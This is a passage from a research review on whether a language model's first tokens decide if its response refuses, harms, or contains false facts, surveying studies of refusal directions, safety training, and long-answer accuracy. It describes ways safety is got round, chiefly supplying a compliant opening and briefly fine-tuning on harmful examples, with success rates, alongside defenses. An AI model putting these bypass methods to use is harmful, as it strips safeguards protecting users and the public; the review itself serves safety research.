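
Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied what is settled before a model writes anything. They examined two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat systems add formatting markers after the request.

At the end of the request, the models' internal states grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, and at the end of the whole prompt, by whether the model would refuse them. When a model would accept a harmful request, its state resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier position, but those for accepted harmless requests at the later one. Both groupings exist before the response begins, and a model can represent a request as harmful even when it is not going to refuse it.

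Zhao and colleagues also altered the internal states directly. They computed a "harmfulness direction", the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless requests, and computed a refusal direction in the same way. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical. Adding either one could make a model refuse a harmless request. To separate the two effects, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

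A reader commenting on the team's summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, so this test may not show that the second direction controls refusal. The authors replied that the direction seems to produce words that mean refusal, which may be shallower than a true decision to decline. This weakens the label "refusal direction" more than it weakens the finding that the two directions differ.

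Since the refusal signal is partly separate from the recognition of harm, an opening could override the first and leave the second in place. Qi and colleagues' second test may be an example, although they didn't examine internal states. Without supplied tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the test requests, so its state after reading them must have favoured refusal. With five tokens supplied, it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of them, so the prompt had not irrevocably settled the outcome.

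The prompt still has some influence after the opening, though. When Howard and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 2.0, 43% of responses to prompts it normally refused departed from its usual opening within four tokens. About half of these, or roughly 21% of all samples, no longer matched any refusal opening on the researchers' list. But on the same benchmark at the same temperature, about 93% of samples were still refusals. Some of the unlisted openings were probably unusually worded refusals. Even so, a response could clearly lose the standard opening and still be a refusal.

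In ordinary use, the prompt makes one kind of opening very likely, and the rest of the response depends on both the prompt and the opening. Because the two nearly always favor the same kind of response, observing normal responses can't show how much each contributes. Experiments can show this by supplying an opening that favors a different kind of response than the prompt does.

### Responses that change course

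Where refusal is concerned, responses seem not to end differently from how they began very often, which is consistent with the premise that the opening tokens decide a response's alignment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) states that in a model that answers without reasoning first, any decision to refuse must occur between the prompt and the response, whereas in a model that reasons first, it could occur at any point in the reasoning. The claim about models that don't reason first is slightly too strong, because some responses begin as if to comply and then decline.

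Howard and colleagues counted how many of the refusals missed by their detector had compliant openings. The detector checks for known refusal openings, so it should miss nearly every refusal of this type. These made up only 4.3% of the missed refusals, and most of the others began with a deflection, an objection or an unlisted form of refusal. As the detector missed an average of about 8% of refusals across the seven models, refusals with compliant openings would make up roughly 0.4% of all refusals. However, the experiments limited responses to 128 tokens, so they could not detect whether a model switched between compliance and refusal after that point.

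The opposite change, from a harmless beginning to a harmful end, is harder to study. Howard and colleagues found that only 0.7% to 1.4% of high-temperature samples were harmful for prompts that a model normally answered harmlessly. This is reassuring about harmless requests, but the same 128-token limit applies, and harm in a long answer may come well after that.

Many responses also don't fit neatly into either category. In Larsen's detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 10.9% of responses complied partially, by giving limited information with warnings, while only 5.9% complied fully, which is the outcome most tests look for. A response that opens with a warning and an offer of general information could end almost anywhere on Young's scale from 0 to 1, depending on how much detail it gives later.

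For some kinds of harm, the opening of a response barely predicts whether the response will be harmful. If a long answer to an ordinary health question contains 20 pieces of advice, each with an independent 1% chance of recommending a dangerous dose, the answer has about an 18% chance of including at least one such recommendation. The first piece of advice accounts for about 4.5% of the variance in whether the answer is harmful, and the last for about 5.5%. The harm comes from independent errors rather than a commitment to harm, so a controller that perfected only the first sentence would prevent hardly any of these errors.

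When a request is deliberately disguised, the model may fail to recognize the harm as it reads the prompt. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that signs of recognition could then appear in the model's internal state while it was writing the harmful response, often too late to change its course. In such cases the response is committed early, before the model's internal state registers the harm.

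Young points out two more limits of a token-based measure. A model might commit to a harmful idea early and still have many ways of wording it, so the point where the meaning becomes fixed may not match any particular token. The conversation can also continue after the response ends, and a model might comply partly in one turn and refuse in the next, or give a series of answers that are harmful only in combination. The harm horizon would then span several responses, and controlling the opening of one would not decide the conversation's outcome.

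## Why training changes the first tokens most

Young introduced the harm horizon to explain why safety training mainly changes a model's opening tokens. Other researchers attribute the pattern to the predictability of refusals, the responses used in training, or token position itself. Which explanation is correct matters for decoding-time control, because if ordinary training cannot change the later tokens, they need another safeguard.

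### Training pressure ends where harm is decided

Young considers a model trained to minimize

λ × (expected harm) + KL(model ‖ base model)

where λ sets how heavily harm counts. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise this quantity fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Position t contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

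Gₜ = E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

Here hₜ is again the expected harm after t tokens. The other term, the score function, is the direction in which to move the weights to make token yₜ more likely. The covariance is zero if every possible token at that position leaves expected harm the same.

The proof starts from the standard identity that the gradient of expected harm is the average, over responses, of harm times the score function. Young splits both factors by position, writing the harm as its overall average plus the changes Δ₁ … Δₙ, and the response's score function as the sum of its tokens' score functions. Multiplying these sums gives a term for every pairing of a change with a token's score function. If the change comes before the token, the term averages zero, because the change is already fixed and the token's score function averages zero over the possible tokens, whose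 probabilities must sum to 1. If the change comes after the token, the term averages zero because the change itself does, whatever the token was. Only the terms that pair a change and a token at the same position remain, and their averages are the covariances.

Suppose a model is equally likely to comply or refuse in its first token, and expected harm is 0.98 if it complies and 0.02 if it refuses. The gradient of expected harm with respect to the log-odds of complying is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.24. If a later choice leaves expected harm at 0.98 either way, the gradient there is zero. The gradient is zero for every choice past the harm horizon, so Young concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well it is carried out.

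The KL penalty pulls the model back toward the base with a force proportional to how far the weights have moved. At the optimum, this pull balances the force moving the weights away from the base, so the weights at a position have moved in proportion to λGₜ. KL divergence grows with the square of that distance, and Gₜ² is at most a constant times the harm information Iₜ, so the divergence is at most a multiple of λ²Iₜ. This derivation requires a small λ and separate weights for each position. Neither holds for a real assistant, whose training may raise the probability of a refusal from near zero to near one.

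### When the horizon is gradual

The strict conclusion requires a strict horizon, within which recovery has no value. If the first ten tokens completely determine the harm score, a response that breaks off and refuses at the eleventh must score as badly as one that continues. If the scorer gives any credit for stopping, the eleventh token carries harm information, which gives training a signal at that position.

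Young's bound on the gradient scales with the square root of harm information, so a later position with 1% of the first token's harm information could have a gradient up to about 10% as large. The bound on its divergence would be 1% of the first token's, but the bounds for a hundred such positions would add up to the first token's.

A better reason for the weak late signal may be that training removes the cases that would produce it. If a model begins to comply with a harmful request half the time and then finishes the harmful answer with probability 0.9, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 for the decision to begin and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 for the decision to continue. If training makes the model begin only 1% of the time but doesn't change what follows, the gradient for continuing falls to 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009. The model is still as bad at stopping once it has begun, and further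 training does little to improve that.

Qi and colleagues had already given essentially this explanation in words. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses that the model itself writes, so a model that has learned to open with a refusal is hardly ever penalized for what it would do after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses written by people, who have no natural reason to write half a harmful answer and then refuse. On this account, training could also change the later tokens, but the training data don't contain the situations in which those tokens would matter.

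### Shared weights

A transformer, the type of network used for nearly all current language models, applies the same weights at every position, which Young addresses in an appendix. Because the weights are shared, their change in training depends on the sum of the gradients from all positions, and it alters the model's predictions everywhere, including past the harm horizon. A KL divergence above zero at late positions is therefore not evidence of deep alignment.

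Young calls these late changes incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with expected harm. But past a strict horizon, expected harm is constant once the earlier tokens are known, and a constant is uncorrelated with everything. The proof can't show how a model behaves after a harmful opening it would almost never have written. Training might even improve that behavior, because the same weights are used at every position, so training a model to say "I cannot" at position 1 could also make it more likely to say so at position 20. Young predicts instead that an aligned model is about as likely as its base model to return to safe text after a harmful opening, but the paper contains no experiments to test this.

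### A refusal that continues itself

Lyu and colleagues start from what the base model can already predict. When a model is trained to imitate a refusal, each token's raw score is pushed up with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A token with probability 0.2 is pushed with strength 0.8, and one with probability 0.99 with strength 0.01. Base models have been trained on text containing many refusals, so once "I cannot" is in place, they can already produce much of the rest, and training on the later tokens changes them little.

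The formal version assumes that, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues show that the sensitivity of predictions after that position to changes in the raw scores is below √(2ε), which is 0.14 for ε = 0.01. They extend the result to many steps of supervised fine-tuning and of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The extension limits the learning rate so that the weights move only a short way in total, which partly assumes the conclusion that late predictions stay close to the base model's.

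In the two Llama base models they tested, the average probability of the next token settled at around 0.5, well short of near-certainty. They call this a "soft analogue" of the assumption. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals 1, but the sensitivity is below 1 for any set of probabilities, so the theorem adds no restriction.

The simpler argument about pushes also weakens. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their average push is 0.5. No push can exceed 1, so the average early push is at most twice the average late one. In a 300-token refusal, the first five tokens could contribute at most 5, while the other 295 would contribute about 148. Something besides the size of the pushes must make training change the opening most. One possible reason is that refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases, so their early pushes add up, while later tokens vary between refusals and their pushes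 may partly cancel.

The explanation also has difficulty accounting for the best-known evidence of shallow alignment, the low KL divergence late in harmful answers. Supervised training on refusals never shows the model a harmful answer, so it would not directly train the model's late predictions there, however much the model learned from every token of the refusals. The explanation by Lyu and colleagues is more useful for DPO, which does train on harmful answers, as the rejected response in each pair.

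### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute this pattern to token position. They argue that the training signal weakens for later tokens because it passes through longer chains of dependence. They also argue that early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) because they influence every later prediction, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

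Neither cause is convincing as it stands. In a transformer, every position passes through the same number of layers, and attention connects distant tokens directly, so the path to the weights is no longer for a late token than for an early one. Early tokens also have no separate weights that could collect more gradient. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position, but their curves show KL divergence and a count of what they call base-favored tokens, not the gradient itself.

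A base-favored token is one to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests with supplied openings, the number of these tokens fell from about 45 in the first three positions to 35 after the fifteenth. On harmless requests it fell from 30 to 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. Bach and colleagues interpret them as preferences that safety training failed to remove. But training has already made these tokens less likely, though perhaps not by enough. If it had changed nothing, the two models would agree and there would be no base-favored tokens. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 assistant, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

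As a remedy, Bach and colleagues took harmful requests and answers, found the 100 tokens that the base model favored most strongly over the aligned one, and penalized the square of the raw scores the trained model gave those tokens. At the same time, they trained the model to imitate a "teacher" whose raw scores were 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes alignment had made. Math problems in the training data helped preserve general ability.

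| Model | Harmful after a supplied opening, before → after | Harmful after later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by less than one percentage point in every model. The gains are large, though one Qwen model still gave harmful answers almost half the time. But the gains don't confirm the explanation, because the method trains on harmful answers at every position, which would also help if the real problem were that ordinary training leaves such answers out. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, simply training on refusals that follow harmful beginnings did nearly as well, with 0.8% harmful responses.

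### How fine-tuning undoes alignment

Qi and colleagues studied the reverse process by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and testing it every two gradient steps. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. At the start, the loss and the gradient were far larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, and the KL divergence from the original aligned model soon became largest for those tokens too.

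The model was trained only to imitate the answers, with no harm score to optimize, so Young's theorem does not apply. The opening still changed most, which the size of the gradients explains well. An aligned model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request almost no probability, so training on that opening produces a large gradient. Once the opening is there, the rest of the answer is much less surprising and produces smaller gradients.

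Harmless data can produce the same peak. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on summarizing conversations and on writing database queries. Alignment had made the model very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples went straight to the answer, so the gradient was again largest at the start. After ten steps, the rate of harmful responses had risen to 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. After more than 600 steps, it was only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early updates also disturb refusals, which begin at the same positions.

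### Holding the first five tokens in place

To test whether the early changes cause the loss of safety, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that resists change more strongly at some positions than at others. For each token it is

−(2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log[P_new(yₜ) / P_old(yₜ)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), P_old is the aligned model's probability before fine-tuning, P_new is the current one, and both depend on the request and the preceding tokens. The constant βₜ sets the resistance at position t. The effect is clearest in the gradient, which is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

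wₜ = 2 / (1 + rᵝ), where r = P_new(yₜ) / P_old(yₜ) and β = βₜ

When training starts, r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the token is trained as usual. Once a token has become ten times more probable, the weight is 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 2. With a large β, a token's probability can therefore grow only a little before training on that token nearly stops. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

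They compared this setting with using the same β at every position. The table shows results from separate fine-tuning runs of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmful examples and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the test requests and solved 25.5% of the math problems.

| Resistance to change | Harmful responses after harmful data | Problems solved after mathematics data |
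|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 throughout | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 throughout | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 throughout | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 37.4% |

The position-weighted setting differs from β = 0.1 throughout only in how it treats the first five tokens, yet it cut harmful responses from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is the most direct evidence that the change at the opening causes the loss of refusals rather than just accompanying it. Strongly resisting change at every token was safer still, but the model could no longer learn the task.

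The result also depends on warming up the learning rate. Because the weight starts at 1, the position-weighted loss gives no protection at the first step, and a few large steps can cause most of the damage. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, 29.1% of responses were still harmful under the position-weighted loss. With harmless data, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the improvement. After training on the summarizing task, it cut harmful responses from 23.4% to 3.8% with the ordinary loss, and the position-weighted loss lowered them only slightly further, to 3.2%.

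A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use such a loss because it controls the training, but someone with a copy of the weights could fine-tune without it. The model also wrote its own openings in the test, so the results don't rule out that it learned from the harmful answers at later token positions, where the loss protects it only weakly, and would produce harmful text after a supplied opening.

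### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts predict that ordinary refusal training changes the first tokens most. They also agree more than their terminology suggests. On Young's formula, too, a token contributes little when the model is nearly certain of it, because a choice made with probability 0.99 has a variance of only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. All the accounts also imply that training on refusals that follow harmful text should deepen alignment, so the success of that method is not evidence for one account over another.

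To test whether position matters by itself, a developer could train a model to restate every request in 50 neutral tokens before refusing or complying. The divergence should peak around token 51 if harm or surprise governs the training signal, and stay at the front if position does. *ShallowDefend* comes close to this design, since its model writes an assessment and a decision before it replies. Training had its main effect on that stretch, but the stretch is also the front of the response, so the result fits either explanation. One of the training options in *ShallowDefend* blocks all gradient from the reply and still changes how the model replies. This confirms that an early decision steers what follows, but doesn't explain why training favours early tokens.

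To separate the effects of harm and surprise, we need a token that has only one of them. Suppose every refusal in the training data ended with the same odd but harmless phrase. A model trained to imitate those refusals would learn the phrase, and the divergence would show a second peak at the end, but training only to reduce harm, with the usual KL penalty, would not teach the phrase. The accounts by Lyu and colleagues and by Young could then both be right, each about a different stage of training, and an assistant that had been through both stages would show both effects.

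Young proposes measuring the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base at each position of a harmful answer, along with the probability that each model switches to a refusal there. If the aligned model diverges from the base at late positions but switches to a refusal no more often, the late changes are incidental. If it switches clearly more often, ordinary training affects refusals at later positions than Young's account allows.

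The disagreement that matters most in practice is whether developers need a new objective or only different starting points. Young argues for a new objective, but the one in the paper makes two changes at once. It adds a penalty for failing to recover, and it applies that penalty to harmful openings that the model would seldom write. An experiment could make only the second change by starting some training responses from harmful openings, letting the model finish them, and scoring the results for harm as before. If the model learned to stop, the old objective was adequate and training had only lacked the right starting points. If it did not, the likely cause would be that the scoring gives no credit for stopping, and more data would not help until someone changed the scoring.

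## Whether false, off-topic or poor answers are decided early

Song and colleagues extend their claim to false and meaningless answers without testing either kind separately. Other researchers have measured falsehood and general quality, mostly without alignment in mind. Their results differ sharply between answers of a few words and answers of several paragraphs.

### Supplying the first token of a short answer

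A person with a word on the tip of the tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They asked the models general-knowledge questions without reference material, then asked the same questions again, starting each response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue with its most probable tokens. The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because a one-token answer would have been supplied in full.

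That one token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and 40% to 50% in every model except the three weakest. A random token lowered accuracy. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic lead-in to an answer did not change it. When the researchers supplied longer stretches of the answer to Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the additional tokens combined.

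Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was also highest at the first token of the answer. It helped predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

One objection is that the supplied token gives away part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To test how much this matters, Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with that of its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely. The four models tested continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67%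 of cases, against 50% by chance. So the models responded to whether the first token was correct, but only moderately, and part of the gain probably comes from the hint.

An unrelated paper with the same main title changed the first token from inside the model. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, worked with eight models of one to eight billion parameters and 500 questions per model. A model scores each candidate token by multiplying its final internal state h with a fixed vector for that token. If u is the right token's vector, scaled to length 1, their edit is

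h′ = h + (T − h·u) u

This sets h·u to T, its median value on the questions the model answered correctly. The correct token then gets about as much support as correct answers normally do. Ruscio and Thompson made the edit only at the first token and let the model write the rest.

Depending on the model, the edit restored the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures but produced a fully correct answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Dividing the second rate by the first for each model shows that, at best, 35% to 45% of the answers that began correctly also ended correctly. This is partly because many names share a first token, and partly because the edit did nothing to support the tokens that followed.

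A wrong start is much more decisive than a correct one. In the paired test by Sok and colleagues, the wrong token almost never led to a correct answer. This is close to true by definition, because an answer with the wrong beginning is usually a different answer. A short answer that starts correctly may still turn out right or wrong. Refusals showed roughly the opposite pattern. A clearly worded refusal nearly settled the outcome, even in base models, while a harmful opening led Llama-2-7B-Chat to a harmful response only about half the time.

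### Finding the right start without the answer

The words "I cannot" suit almost any dangerous request, so a controller can insert them regardless of the details. But the right first token of a factual answer depends on the question, and a controller would need to have much of the answer already to supply it.

Sok and colleagues checked whether a model could find the right start by itself. They had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each question and keep the continuation it scored highest. For two thirds of the questions, at least one character led to a correct answer. But the search improved results only about as much as beam search, a standard method that tracks several candidate answers at once, because the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one. The researchers conclude that choosing a start requires evidence from outside the model,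 such as retrieved documents.

The failure also tends to begin before the model writes anything. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt format and wrongly under another. They copied the model's internal state from the successful version into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, while copying the state from a successful version of a different question restored it in at most 12.0%. Each model supplied only 18 to 45 such pairs, so the individual rates are rough, but the gap is wide. When a short answer begins with the wrong token, the error often arose while the model was reading the prompt, much as the prompt nearly settles whether the model will refuse before it writes the first token.

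### Wrong verdicts that the model goes on to defend

An early error can also produce further errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The sets asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They chose problems that take several steps to solve, but GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time.

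Whenever either model gave a wrong verdict, it went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. In a new conversation, the researchers then asked each model about the false claims from its own justifications. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Most of the false claims therefore arose because the model had to continue from a wrong verdict, not because it lacked the knowledge.

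This is the best evidence that premise 3 can hold for falsehood, since the first token led to errors that the model would otherwise have avoided. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 hardly changed the error rates. Asking the models to reason before they answered moved the verdict from the first token to the end. This removed all errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions.

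The accuracy figures are less informative than they look because every question in a set had the same correct answer ("Yes" for the primes, "No" for the other two). A model biased toward the opposite answer would therefore fail nearly every question. GPT-4 averaged only 16.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests such a bias. The models also date from 2023, and many current assistants reason before they state a verdict. More recent results from Sok and colleagues suggest that the first token is still the weak point when a model has to answer immediately.

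### False statements can begin anywhere

In longer text, a false statement usually begins partway through the response. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied responses by three Llama-2 chat models and one Mistral model to questions, summarization tasks and requests to describe data. Annotators had marked every span that contradicted the source material or had no basis in it. Snel and Oh measured how well simple signals such as entropy separated the tokens in these spans from all other tokens.

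In all four models, the AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false span but barely above 0.5 for later tokens in the same span. The typical span was only six to eight tokens long. As with a short wrong answer, the model seems to be uncertain when it begins a false name or date and then to complete it with ordinary confidence.

These spans could lie anywhere in a response, and the pattern held for later spans as well as for the first. Snel and Oh's counts imply that 45% to 58% of the false spans, depending on the model, came after another false span in the same response. Between two such spans, the model had returned to statements that the annotators accepted as supported, so the later span was a separate error. This suggests that a false statement constrains the next few words much more than the rest of the response.

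A stricter test would compare the first token of a false name with the first token of a true one, which may be nearly as uncertain. Snel and Oh don't do this, and most of the other tokens in their comparison come in the middle of a phrase, where entropy is low anyway. Sok and colleagues make the stricter comparison for short answers and find that the first token's entropy still separates right from wrong, though only weakly in some models. They suggest that the equivalent in a long text would be the first token of each factual claim.

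### Where errors fall in long answers

Several studies have found long answers that begin accurately and get worse. If the opening decided whether a long answer was true, we would instead expect some answers to contain errors throughout and others to contain none.

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama-2-70B write biographies of 500 people, split each one into about 44 separate facts, and checked the facts against Wikipedia. They measured drift by looking for the point that best divides true facts from false ones:

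drift score = largest value, over all k, of ½ × (share of true facts among the first k + share of false facts among the rest)

A biography that is entirely true up to some point and entirely false afterwards scores 1. The average was 0.78, and six other models, including GPT-4, averaged between 0.77 and 0.79.

The score somewhat overstates drift, because it always uses the dividing point that gives the highest value. If a text has four facts that are true, false, true and false, dividing it after the first gives ½ × (1 + ⅔) ≈ 0.83, even though the text doesn't drift. The distortion is smaller in texts with dozens of facts, and the researchers checked for it by comparing the scores with those of the same facts in random order. Somewhat more than 40% of the biographies drifted by more than chance would explain.

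When drift occurred, it often came early. In 37% of the biographies, the dividing point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% contained ten true facts before the first false one. But the pattern of true and false facts probably depended more on the name in the prompt than on the opening, because the drift score varied with how well known the person was. Scores for the most famous people clustered around one value, while those for obscure people fell into two groups, perhaps because the model either gave the few facts it had learned and then made up the rest, or mixed true and false facts throughout.

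Ending each biography at its dividing point would have raised accuracy from 44.6% to 81.7%. It would have removed 92% of the false facts, but also 58% of the true ones. Finding that point requires knowing which facts are false. Without that knowledge, a program could stop as soon as the end-of-text token was among the five most probable, which gave 58.0% accuracy and kept 43% of the true facts.

Newer models make far fewer errors, but the errors are still more common later in the response. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. When they requested 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% when they requested 500. Accuracy was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across everything after the first. Those later sentences contained about 60 facts on average,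 of which five or six were false. A controller that perfected the first sentence would therefore be correcting the part with the fewest errors.

Summaries show a similar decline, though not in every model. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries of Wikipedia articles into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part, from 0 to 1.

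| Model and length of source | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini also got worse toward the end, while Mistral-7B often did worst at the start. The decline doesn't seem to come from the nature of summaries, because scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered. In one experiment, the researchers reduced late errors by having Llama-3.1-8B summarize the source piece by piece and merge the results. The score of the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75, while the score of the first fifth barely changed.

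Models that describe images are prone to the same problem. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested three of them on 500 photographs and found that they mentioned objects that weren't in the picture more often in later parts of their descriptions.

### Whether early errors cause the later ones

Errors can increase toward the end of a text and still be decided early if the first mistake causes the later ones. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) mentions this explanation, noting that earlier work often found more false claims later in a text "as errors accumulate". Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested it by making a fact in the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography false and having the model continue from there.

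| | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered first sentence | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The alteration cut the accuracy of the first sentence by 14 points and left the rest essentially unchanged. Errors in the unaltered biographies were also nearly independent. The correlation between errors in adjacent facts was about 0.1, and between facts further apart it was close to zero.

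However, the kind of alteration matters. In the researchers' example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day. Few later facts in a biography depend on the exact date of birth, so the error had little chance to spread. An opening that gave Ford the wrong profession might have caused many more errors. The experiment is good evidence that a false detail doesn't make a model less truthful in general, but some openings could still lead to errors in everything that follows.

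Zhao, Liu and colleagues think the later errors arise because the model runs out of facts it has learned reliably. To test this, they compared 400 words on one aspect of a person's life with 200 words on each of two aspects. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same aspects equally. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model switched aspects halfway. The length of the preceding text did not affect accuracy by itself, since a section on the person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it.

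That explanation fits biographies written from memory better than summaries, where the source document supplies the facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues suspect that a model's attention gradually shifts from the source to its own text as it writes a long summary. They found this shift in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Mistral-7B. That matches the difference in errors between the two models but doesn't establish that the shift causes the errors. Neither explanation gives the opening of the response a special role.

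### Losing the topic

There is less evidence on relevance. Spataru and colleagues include it in their definition of drift, but they count a fact as correct only if it is both true and relevant, so their rates don't separate the two. Their examples suggest that responses also go off-topic late. Some biographies started well, then kept repeating nearly identical statements. In others, the model ended by attributing facts about someone else, such as a relative, to its subject. When given a lookup tool, Llama-2-70B sometimes finished the biography and then began a new paragraph about how to use the tool.

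Irrelevant statements seem to be rare in newer models' responses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues left out the relevance check that an earlier fact-checking method had used, partly because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses they studied. A response that misses the point of the question from its first sentence would fit premise 3 well, but none of these studies measured how often that happens.

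### What the first half of a response reveals about its quality

The evidence on overall quality looks more favorable to the premise. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used four datasets that give a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, and cut every response to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested how often each model scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Language models wrote the responses in three of the datasets, and people wrote those in the fourth, SHP.

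| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The reward models did about as well with half of each response as with all of it, and RLHFlow did considerably better with half. These overall scores average out large changes in both directions. When Skywork was given 40% of each response, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning but fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat. Such a large gain from removing text suggests that some of the removed text was misleading, or that the results are noisy.

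Training a model directly on the shortened pairs gave similar results. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a fixed baseline model. After adjusting for length, GPT-4o preferred the Llama model's responses 21.5% of the time before training and 24.9% after training on full responses. Training on the first half of each response gave 25.2%, and training on the first 40% gave 24.9%. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, which was no better than before training.

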